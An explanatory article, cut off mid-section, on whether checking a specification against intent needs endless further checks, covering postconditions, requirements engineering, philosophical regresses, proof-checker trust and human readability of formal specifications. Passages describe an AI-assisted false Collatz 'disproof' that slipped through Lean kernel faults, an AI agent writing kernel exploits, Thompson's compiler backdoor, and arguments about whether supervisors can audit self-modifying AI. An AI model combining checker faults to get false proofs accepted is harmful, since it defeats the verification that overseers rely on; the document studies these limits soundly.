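# Recursive specification: does checking a statement of intent always need another checker?

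## Intent, statement and system: what is checked against what

When a person wants a program or an AI system to do something, someone writes down what they want so that people or other programs can check the system against it. The written statement can be wrong, so someone has to check it too, and whatever they use for that check can also be wrong. Recursive specification is the problem of whether this checking ever ends. The first step, finding out what a system is for and writing it down, is called requirements engineering, and software engineers have worked on it for decades.

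### One request, two readings

A programmer types "remove duplicates" and has the list [1,2,3,2,4] in mind. On one reading the program should keep a single copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. On another it should throw out every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, took the example from HumanEval, a popular set of test problems for code-writing models, where the intended answer is [1,3,4]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the code that a large language model typically writes for such a request:

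```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function turns each number into a dictionary key. A dictionary holds each key only once, so the second 2 disappears. The result is [1,2,3,4], which is wrong for this programmer, though nothing in the code looks wrong.

Suppose the programmer now wants a guarantee, and so needs a postcondition: a formal condition on input and output that must hold whenever the program finishes. Endres and colleagues show two that GPT-4 wrote for this task. With the variable names made uniform, the first is:

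```
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))
```

The output must contain as many distinct values as the input. The proof that the code satisfies this is short. Every number in the input becomes a key and nothing else does, so the input and output contain the same distinct values and the two counts agree. This holds for every list of integers. The programmer then has a mathematical proof that the code meets this requirement, but still gets [1,2,3,4].

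The second postcondition fits the other reading:

```
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

Every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input. The same code now fails, because 2 occurs twice.

A very similar case occurred in practice. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a collection of small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The collection kept a model-written program only if Dafny could prove that it met its specification. For a task about removing duplicates, GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each repeated element, when the task called for removing every copy. The program passed the verifier even though human reviewers had marked the entry as wrong.

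### Why a machine can do one check and not the other

The *intent* is what the programmer meant, before or apart from any wording. A *statement of intent* is any written version of it, such as the two typed words or any of the assertions above. A *specification* is a statement precise enough for someone to test or prove a system against it. *Verification* checks whether the system satisfies its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification matches the intent. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, the software engineer Barry Boehm suggested in 1984 telling the two apart by asking "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. In the example, verification against the first assertion succeeds, but validation fails.

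Verification compares two formal objects, such as a program and a postcondition. The programming language fixes the program's meaning and logic fixes the postcondition's, so whether the program satisfies the postcondition is a mathematical question. Verifiers can answer many such questions automatically, but not all. Validation compares a formal object with what somebody has in mind. Lahiri argued in 2024 that, for this reason, no algorithm can establish that a specification adheres to the user's intent. Writing the intent out at greater length does not solve the problem, because the longer text is another statement of intent that may also be wrong.

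In practice, engineers check requirements with the people concerned. In NASA's software engineering handbook, validation includes confirming with stakeholders that the requirements are correct, complete, clear and consistent. Researchers who need an automatic score use a substitute. Endres and colleagues, for instance, treat a reference program and its tests as the truth about what the user wants, and they say that this stands in for a check nobody can write.

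### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can miss the intent in two directions. It is *sound* if it rejects no behaviour the person would accept, and *complete* if it rejects every behaviour the person would not accept. (Logicians use the same two words for properties of proof systems, which is a separate matter.) Both assertions above have faults of this kind, and so does an improved version. Lahiri pairs the second assertion with another line, which requires the program to return every number that occurs once:

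```
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

The table takes the programmer who wants [1,3,4] and runs several possible outputs for [1,2,3,2,4] through the conditions.

| Output | Does the person accept it? | Equal count of distinct values | Returned numbers occur once in the input | Same, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
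| [1,2,3,4] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | no | rejects | accepts | accepts |

The first condition is neither sound nor complete because it rejects the correct answer and accepts the unchanged input. The second is sound, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The extra line rules out the empty list but still allows [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate.

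The improved pair also accepts [4,3,1], which none of the three columns includes. The request did not mention order. If the programmer cares about order, the pair is incomplete here too, and if not, adding a line that fixed the order would make the specification unsound. The assertions alone cannot settle this, because soundness and completeness are relations between a specification and what some person would accept. Researchers estimate soundness and completeness from example inputs and outputs.

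A vacuous specification, which a program satisfies for a trivial reason, is the extreme case of incompleteness, and it is common. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) tested GPT-4 on one-line descriptions of 178 small tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Dafny verified a program for 104 of them, but 48 of those programs had no postcondition, so there was nothing for the code to violate. With a more elaborate prompt that included worked examples, Dafny verified 114 programs, all with postconditions. Two of the researchers read the postconditions by hand and judged 103 strong, 3 weak and 8 wrong. One of the weak ones, for a task to interleave three sequences into one, specified the length of the result but not the order of its values. The same prompt produced 52 verified programs with PaLM-2, a Google model of the time, but 14 had the wrong postcondition because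 the model had misinterpreted the task.

Those models are old, but the failure persists. *Vericoding* means producing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of successful outputs, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Sampling only successes probably inflates the 9% somewhat, since a weak specification is easier to satisfy. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats acceptance by the verifier as only the first of three results to report. The second is whether the proof refers to anything in the specification, which a program can check from the syntax, and the third is whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

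### Zave and Jackson's scheme

A function on lists hardly touches the world. Most systems do, and for them Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a scheme in the 1990s that requirements engineers still teach. It has three parts. The requirement R describes how the customer wants the world to be. The domain knowledge K describes how the world is anyway, whatever the machine does. The specification S describes the machine's behaviour, and it mentions only things the machine can sense or control. The three have to fit together so that

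K, S ⊢ R

which means that R can be proved from K and S.

Jackson (1997) uses a lift as an example in *The meaning of requirements*. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor. The machine cannot detect the car's position directly and has only a sensor at each floor and a motor switch. Two facts about the equipment make these enough: the sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches once the motor is off. So the specification can be to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch the motor off, which stops the car 0.25 inches below the floor.

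If K is false, the proof remains valid but the system fails. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, illustrate this with an airliner that overran a runway. The requirement was that the pilot could engage reverse thrust exactly when the aircraft was moving on the runway. The designers assumed that the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and that sensors give pulses exactly when the wheels turn. It follows that the software should allow reverse thrust exactly when it detects pulses. The runway was wet and the aircraft slid on a film of water without its wheels turning, so the software, as specified, blocked the pilot's command.

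Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's five conditions for finishing requirements engineering. Two of them call for proofs that R follows from K and S and that K and S are consistent. By contrast, each requirement in R must be "validated (checked informally)" as acceptable to the customer, and R as a whole must be validated as expressing all the customer's desires for the project.

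| What is compared | With what | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The program | S | test or proof |
| K and S | R | proof |
| K | the world | informal |
| R | the person's intent | informal |

The scheme specifies where the step in the last row occurs and what must be true at the end of it, but gives no procedure for carrying it out. In the remove-duplicates case, K is close to empty and R and S are practically the same condition, so the whole failure occurs in that step.

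Even when R is formal, somebody still has to tie its terms to things in the world. Jackson does this with *designations*, informal rules for recognising when a formal term applies. For example, "Mother(x, y)" might stand for "x is the genetic mother of y", which leaves out stepmothers. He traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a missing designation. The control panel was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson concedes that every designation is imperfect, and asks only that it be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

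### From a prompt to a full specification

Statements of intent differ in how precisely they specify behaviour and in whether a program can mechanically check code against them. A plain-language prompt is the least precise and does not allow such a check. Lahiri orders the kinds that do by how much behaviour they cover.

A test gives one input, [1,2,3,2,4], and its expected output, [1,3,4]. This rules out the keep-one-copy reading, but a program that returned [1,3,4] for every input would still pass.

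A code contract, such as the assertions above, applies to any input. The computer evaluates it each time the program runs, so it catches violations when they occur but guarantees nothing about inputs that have not come up yet. Logical contracts, in languages like Dafny, F* and Verus, can cover infinitely many cases, and a verifier tries to prove before the program runs that no input violates them. Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one narrow kind of task, are at the far end of the range. Their specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them.

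Each step along this range lets verification guarantee more, but it also adds formal text that somebody has to validate. Such text takes a long time to write. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* reports that two of its researchers needed about 220 hours to write 50 small verified programs with their specifications, even with Python solutions to work from.

### Why the statement now gets the attention

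When OpenAI's Codex model appeared in 2021, coding assistants suggested a line or a small block at a time. Developers read each suggestion before accepting it, so they had a chance to catch intent errors. According to Lahiri, agents now write, test and debug whole features from brief instructions, faster than people can review the results, and some developers accept the code without reading it. He concludes that formal specifications become the only scalable way to check such code against what the user wanted.

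That conclusion depends on who writes the specifications. Lahiri expects the same models to write them, and specifying may be the harder job. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in VERINA, a set of 189 problems in the proof assistant Lean, and correct specifications for 52.3%. Newer models have overtaken o3, so these scores are out of date, but the gap between them is still a reason for care. A developer who reads the specification instead of the code is relying on a text that a model may also have written. In the remove-duplicates case, that text is longer than the line of code it constrains.

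## The regress argument and the places where it can be broken

Zave and Jackson leave the comparison between a requirement and a person's intent to informal checking. The regress argument is an attempt to show that no such checking can ever be finished. It has four lines:

1. A statement of intent can fail to match the intent.
2. A person may rely on a statement only if some check has found that it matches.
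3. Every check uses a criterion of what counts as a match, and that criterion can be wrong.
4. So a person may rely on a check only if a further check has found its criterion right.

Line 4 then applies to the further check too, and so on without end. Suppose the programmer who typed "remove duplicates" tests a postcondition on a few lists. The expected outputs are now the criterion, and the programmer may have typed one of them wrongly. A colleague can review them, but the colleague's understanding of the task may also be wrong.

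The ancient sceptics knew this pattern in a general form. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around 200 AD, Sextus Empiricus described three things that can happen when someone keeps asking what supports a claim. The series of supports may go on for ever, it may lead back to the original claim, or the speaker may stop somewhere and assume the rest. He made a similar point about the criterion of truth. To settle a dispute over which criterion is right, people need a criterion they already agree on. The sceptics advised suspending judgement.

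Programmers cannot carry out an endless series of checks, but they do end up in the other two situations, going in a circle or stopping at an assumption. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes something close to a circle. When a proof that a program meets its specification fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and people almost always adjust both until the two match. Endres and colleagues stop at an assumption when they treat a reference program and its tests as the truth.

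Line 1 is true of most requests, though it has exceptions. Chess players who agree to play by the printed rules have made the text itself the thing they want, so it cannot fail to match. The weaker point is the step to line 4. Line 2 makes a demand on statements, and line 4 makes the same demand on checks, which does not follow without a further reason. People have offered at least three such reasons, and they lead to different regresses:

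- **Meaning.** Someone has to read any text that explains a rule, and so seems to need another rule for reading it.
- **Evidence.** A checker's verdict is worth something only if the checker is reliable, and someone seems to have to show that it is.
- **Tools.** A program that checks other things may itself have faults.

### Rules for reading rules

Lewis Carroll gave a pure version of the regress of meaning in 1895, in a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept an extra premise, that if the first two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts it and asks why he must now accept the conclusion. Achilles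 then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true, and the Tortoise responds in the same way.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is something the reasoner applies, not another premise, and that adding premises cannot replace applying it. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, works this way. It treats axioms and theorems as data, while its own code carries out the basic rules of inference, so it needs no premise permitting it to apply them.

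Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the problem from logic to rules in general. In sections 85 to 87, he argues that a signpost doesn't itself settle whether to walk in the direction of its arrow or the opposite one, and that a second sign explaining the first would also need interpreting. Sections 198 to 201 develop this into a paradox. Any action can be interpreted either as following a given rule or as breaking it, so there seems to be no such thing as following or breaking a rule.

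Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) illustrates the regress with arithmetic. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both operations, and the sceptic can reinterpret the words of any instructions she once gave herself in the same way. Her dispositions don't settle which operation she meant either, because she is disposed to make some mistakes and has no disposition to answer when the numbers are too long for her to consider. Kripke responds by accepting that no fact about her alone settles it. Other people count her as meaning addition when her answers agree with theirs.

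This doubt is much deeper than the one about "remove duplicates". That programmer can say which of two readings was right once someone points them out, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there was any fact about which reading was right. If the sceptic were correct, no sentence would have a settled meaning, including the sentences of the regress argument. The regress of meaning therefore gives no special reason to distrust specifications.

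Wittgenstein replies in section 201 itself that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. Someone brought up with signposts just walks the way the arrow points. Critics of Kripke complain that he builds his paradox from the start of the section and gives too little weight to this reply.

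The reply stops the regress, but it does not guarantee that a statement will be understood as intended. Two programmers can each act on their natural understanding of "remove duplicates", without interpreting it, and still disagree. Section 87 is more useful here, because Wittgenstein says there that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, and need not exclude every misunderstanding someone could imagine. For specifications, this means a further check needs a reason, such as a misreading that people or models are known to make.

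### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

A cook who reads an accurate oven thermometer knows how hot the oven is, even if the cook could not show that the thermometer is accurate. Many philosophers of knowledge, called externalists, think this is true of reliable methods in general, so a check has to be reliable, but nobody has to establish its reliability before using it. If they are right, line 4 is false, because it requires someone to have checked a condition that only has to hold.

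This answers the sceptic better than it helps a person who has to choose a thermometer. Someone deciding between two ways of validating a specification wants evidence about which works better, and that evidence can be finite. Smith points out that people accept programs because the programs have worked reasonably well for a long time where people use them, and seldom because of a proof. A proof is at best extra insurance on top of that experience.

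Smith adds that people or machines learn from acting on a model only if they have instruments good enough to notice a failure, a way to revise the model, and the luck to recover from small mistakes. His example of a system without these conditions is the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which engineers expected to need at least ten million lines of code. Nobody could test it in a real nuclear attack and then correct it. A simulated attack would not be enough, because the simulation would rest on the same kind of model that needed testing.

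So the regress of evidence can end in a record of performance, when failures are visible and people can survive them. How far one AI judge's record supports another's verdict depends on whether they make the same mistakes, which has to be measured. But someone must always be able to recognise a failure. If a log shows that a program returned [1,2,3,4] a thousand times, only someone who knows that the user wanted [1,3,4] can tell that the program failed.

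### How far people know their own intentions

The obvious person to ask is the user. If the programmer is shown [1,2,3,4] and says "no, I wanted the repeated numbers gone altogether", normally nobody asks her for evidence. Unlike other people, she does not usually have to work out what she meant from her words and behaviour. Philosophers call this *first-person authority*. She can still be wrong, through carelessness or self-deception, but others need a particular reason to overrule her.

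This authority weakens line 3, because when she judges an output she understands, she does not consult a separate criterion that she might have copied down wrongly. Her verdict is also a better stopping point than the arbitrary assumption the sceptics had in mind, because there is a reason to accept it and particular evidence can still overturn it.

However, her authority covers only which outputs she wants, not what a formal text means. Understanding an assertion is an ordinary skill that she may be bad at. She may read `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))`, mistakenly think it excludes repeated numbers, and approve it.

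Her intent may also be unsettled. If someone asks whether [4,3,1] would do as well as [1,3,4], she may never have thought about order, in which case she decides as she answers. There is evidence that people settle their criteria partly while judging. A specification written before she was asked could not have matched her intent about order, because she had not yet formed one.

Most large systems have more than one person behind them. Smith imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the president thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers then ask for systems to monitor radar, the computer companies receive a request to handle six kinds of radar pattern, and finally a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Each of them can say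 what they wanted, but the program may do exactly what the technician intended and still fail everyone else. Smith also asks whether the standard should be what people would say, twenty years later, that they ought to have intended, which nobody can report in advance.

### The proof checker is also a program

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates the question of whether a file really contains a proof in a given logic from the question of what theorem the file proves. A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because the second requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. To make that comparison, a human reader needs to understand only the logic, the final statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly. The reader can skip the lemmas, which may make up most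 of the file. Pollack allows that in a distant future mathematicians might state all new claims in formal terms that they already accept, so that everyday work would no longer require the informal comparison.

The regress of tools concerns only the machine's question, and the standard response is to make the trusted program small. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains one way to do this, the de Bruijn criterion. The proof assistant stores the complete low-level proof, and a separate program checks that each step follows the rules of the logic. This checker can be short even if the proof runs to megabytes. The alternative LCF architecture uses the programming language's type system to ensure that only a small core of code, now called the *kernel*, can create an object of type "theorem", so faults elsewhere in the assistant cannot produce a false theorem.

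A small checker makes this regress different from a series in which every check is as hard as the last. Someone who cannot read a huge proof may still be able to read the program that checks it. Pollack calls this using personal intuition to believe the mechanism instead of the proof. This depends on the checker being small. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, a theorem prover whose code was for a time longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs.

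A short checker still runs on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. In 1989 Bevier, Hunt, Moore and Young showed how to describe such layers formally and verify each against the one below. But that verification is another large proof, which needs a trusted checker, and Pollack concludes that the procedure "cannot be well founded". The lowest layer also runs on a physical machine, whose behaviour people know only from experiment. Pollack suggests that a computer simple enough to understand directly might be able to check the verification of a more realistic one. In practice, he proposes repeating the check with different compilers, machines and checkers, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in all of them by chance.

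Deliberate faults are harder to guard against. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how he tampered with a C compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions. When the altered compiler compiled the UNIX login program, it made the program also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this alteration, so he added a second, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source. Compiling the clean source with the installed compiler then produced another compromised compiler. Reading a proof checker's source would not reveal an attack of this kind. Thompson concluded that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

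Several real cases arose in the proof assistant Lean in the summer of 2026. Notes published by Lean (2026) on 22 July describe a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition and from which every other statement follows. An attacker able to exploit it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the fault did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

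A more serious case followed within days. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account of it by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the fault, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

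The kernel mishandled certain data types defined inside other data types. It built an auxiliary type and dropped any parameter that the type's fields did not mention. It then never checked what someone had supplied for that parameter, so an invalid expression could go undetected there. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but the exploit sent the definition straight to the kernel. The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs did not stop the exploit, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its notes of 28 July.

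An independent checker called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, did inspect that parameter. The false proof still passed a week-old version of nanoda, because the hidden expression exploited an unrelated fault in that version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if people keep both checkers up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct faults. That is fair for accidental errors, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a separate fault in each checker and combine them, so Pollack's reasoning about chance gives less assurance in that case.

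The notes that Lean (2026) published on 21 August list more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported one of them, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The table compares the official kernel with two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested data types (July) | lacked the fault, but an older version accepted the proof through another | had the same fault |
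| Wrong test for whether a term is a proposition (August) | also accepted the false proof | developers believe it was unaffected |
| Stored results of equality comparisons (August) | rejected both exploits | not reported |
| Overflow of a memory counter (August) | unaffected | not reported |

In the first row, lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. This is a *shared blind spot*, an error that several checkers miss for the same reason. A second checker that copies the first one's design adds little assurance. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

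These faults all concern whether a proof is valid. A kernel without them would still accept the valid but unhelpful proof about the remove-duplicates code.

### Smith and Fetzer on models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's designers had not considered. Smith opens with this case and argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the error. If the designers' model of the sky left out the moon, their formal specification would have left it out too, and the program could have satisfied that specification perfectly.

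On Smith's account, a program relates to a model, and the model relates to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to models, but no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Every model leaves something out, because a model that included everything would be useless. A proof of correctness compares the program only with the specification, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call its result *relative consistency* and drop the word "correctness".

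A specification can fail to capture what the programmer wanted even when the problem is purely mathematical. In one of his examples, a program must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes it, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

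Similarly, a contract for a refrigerator may specify a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a maximum power and a volume, but not rule out a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. Such a contract is incomplete. It may also be unsound, because a running toaster placed inside would make the refrigerator too warm to meet the specification, but nobody would call the refrigerator defective. People normally rely on common sense to fill such gaps, and Smith thinks no specification can list everything it relies on.

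The philosopher James Fetzer made a narrower argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are abstract, from programs running on physical machines. A mathematician can prove something about an algorithm with certainty, but a running program is part of a causal system, and people can only know about it through experience and with some uncertainty, as with other physical things. Fetzer concluded that verification cannot give a mathematical guarantee of how a program will perform. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* reviews the angry debate that followed.

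Most of Fetzer's critics conceded that verification cannot guarantee how a program will behave, but they still defended its use. Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young replied that verification is a physical science that aims to make very accurate predictions. A physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the difference is small enough to ignore. Dobson and Randell thought that supporters of verification had oversold it. They added that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the reasons for believing that it works. A proof can support that belief by ruling out certain kinds of error.

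Barwise argues that both sides tended to commit what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing it models. Theorems about a model of a computer are certain, but how well they apply to a real computer depends on how well the model fits it, as in any applied mathematics. The fit is unusually good for computers because people built them and understand them fairly well. He therefore rejects Fetzer's pessimism about verifying programs.

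Barwise is much less confident about whole computer systems, which include users and surroundings. A model of such a system has to cover what users believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can use a mouse. Many errors in programs people use come from situations nobody anticipated. Barwise also notes that errors often enter when someone translates an English description into a formal specification, so he wants programmers to first describe the algorithm in the ordinary language of mathematicians.

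These gaps need different remedies. Fetzer's gap is between the machine and the mathematics of its program, and engineers narrow it by testing hardware. The moonrise incident was a failure of domain knowledge, K in Zave and Jackson's scheme, and better observation of the sky would have corrected it. Only the person who wanted the factors could say what was wrong with the factoring program. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety whom egdaylight quotes, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, the gap Fetzer emphasised has caused the least trouble in practice.

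### Two recent claims of impossibility

Two recent papers claim that some of this checking is impossible in principle for AI systems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that can compute anything computable and can rewrite themselves. The paper treats safety as a property P, a fixed set of acceptable input-output behaviours. The question is whether an algorithm can decide, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to P.

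Let P be the set of program behaviours that count as safe. By Rice's theorem of 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is in P, unless P contains every computable behaviour or none. To see why, suppose that a program that never produces an output is unsafe, and choose some safe program F. Take any program M and input w, and build a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves like F. If M halts on w, the new program behaves like F and is safe. If M runs for ever, the new program never produces an output and is unsafe. An algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore tell whether M halts on w, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M and w. If a program that never produces an output counts as safe, the same construction works with an unsafe program in place of F.

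Gumbau Mezquita extends this result. Real computers are finite, and the question is computable for any one fixed finite structure, though in the worst case it takes an impractical amount of computation. It becomes undecidable again for all finite structures together, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. The paper argues that adding a supervisor does not help either, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor.

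The theorems of Rice and Trakhtenbrot limit procedures that must give the right answer for every program. They do not prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. For example, the proof about distinct values in the remove-duplicates code covers infinitely many inputs, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out. A verifier can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, so that it rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions are possible and calls them sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness.

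The step about supervisors is the weakest. It assumes that a supervisor has to work out for itself whether a system is safe. A supervisor could instead require the system to supply a proof and then check it. Checking a proof takes a far simpler program than finding one, and the de Bruijn criterion depends on this difference. The method is incomplete because some safe systems could not supply a proof, but the supervisors do not have to become more and more general.

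The paper takes P as given, so none of this concerns whether a statement matches an intent. Even a perfect oracle for whether a program has property P would not tell us whether people want P, and a person can still recognise that P is wrong even though P is undecidable.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, does address that match. The claim is that no specification can completely capture harm if the truth about harm lies outside the specification. Young states it in information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the classification before seeing the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that

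I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

Young gives only a sketch of a proof. Because O is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this. But being external does not imply containing extra information. In standard information theory,

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty left once the specification is known. It is zero whenever the specification settles every case, regardless of where the truth about those cases comes from. Suppose there are four equally likely situations and a person considers exactly one of them harmful. Then H(O) is about 0.81 bits. If someone else writes a rule that picks out the same situation, the rule supplies all 0.81 bits and nothing remains. The strict inequality is therefore an assumption about harm in the real world,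 and the sketch does not prove it.

Young proposes to test the idea by measurement and imagines 1,000 medical triage cases in which H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4 bits. A result like that would show a gap in one system, but not that every system must have one. The weaker inequality that Young offers for testing, I(O;I) ≤ H(O), holds for any two variables by definition, so no measurement could refute it.

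The paper also defines *semantic entropy*, the uncertainty over what a word means. If "remove duplicates" has two equally likely readings, its semantic entropy is one bit, and one question to the programmer can remove it. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment while any semantic entropy remains. This is more plausible for "harm", which one question will not settle. In Young's triage example, the choice is between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. People who understand each other perfectly may still choose differently, so a single specification cannot agree with all of them. As in Smith's chain from the voters to the technician, several people have different intents and someone has to decide whose counts.

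## A person reads the statement

The most direct way to check a statement of intent is to have someone read it and say whether it matches the intent. The reader may be the person whose intent it is, or a specialist who reads formulas better but knows the intent only second-hand. In experiments, readers usually compare a formal text with an English description or the rules of a game.

A reader who approves a postcondition for "remove duplicates" is claiming that it is sound and complete for every possible list. The reader can think through only a few lists, so most of the claim concerns cases that nobody has looked at. Rejecting the postcondition is easier to justify, because one list that it handles wrongly is enough.

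To justify saying that the statement matches the intent, the reader has to work out what the text means and then look for behaviour on which the two differ. People make mistakes at both steps.

### Two experiments with a robot game

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Engineers use it to specify how robots may move. The letter G followed by a time interval means "at every moment in this interval", and F means "at some moment in this interval". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote this example from earlier research on learning such rules from data:

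```
(φ1 and φ2) or (not φ1 and φ3)

φ1 = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
φ2 = G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
φ3 = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 throughout 473 to 490. If z is at or above 1.69 at any moment from 470 to 491, y must be below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. "Not φ1" is true if z is at or above 1.69 for a single moment, though it is easy to misread it as meaning that z stays there the whole time.

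Researchers often describe such formulas as interpretable to humans. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than their authors. So they recruited 62 people, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from formal methods research groups, to check specifications for a game of capture the flag.

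The game took place on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification, drawn from a set of 60. For each one they chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
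- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. On average they answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

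Participants said they preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, within the fairly short range the experiment covered.

The participants tended to approve the specifications. More often than not, they were right about valid ones and wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped searching once they found one winning plan. In an invented example, the rules tell a robot to keep away from the red agents for the first 10 steps and to bring the flag home within 30. A reader can easily picture a winning route, but the robot could also obey both rules and walk into a red agent at step 15.

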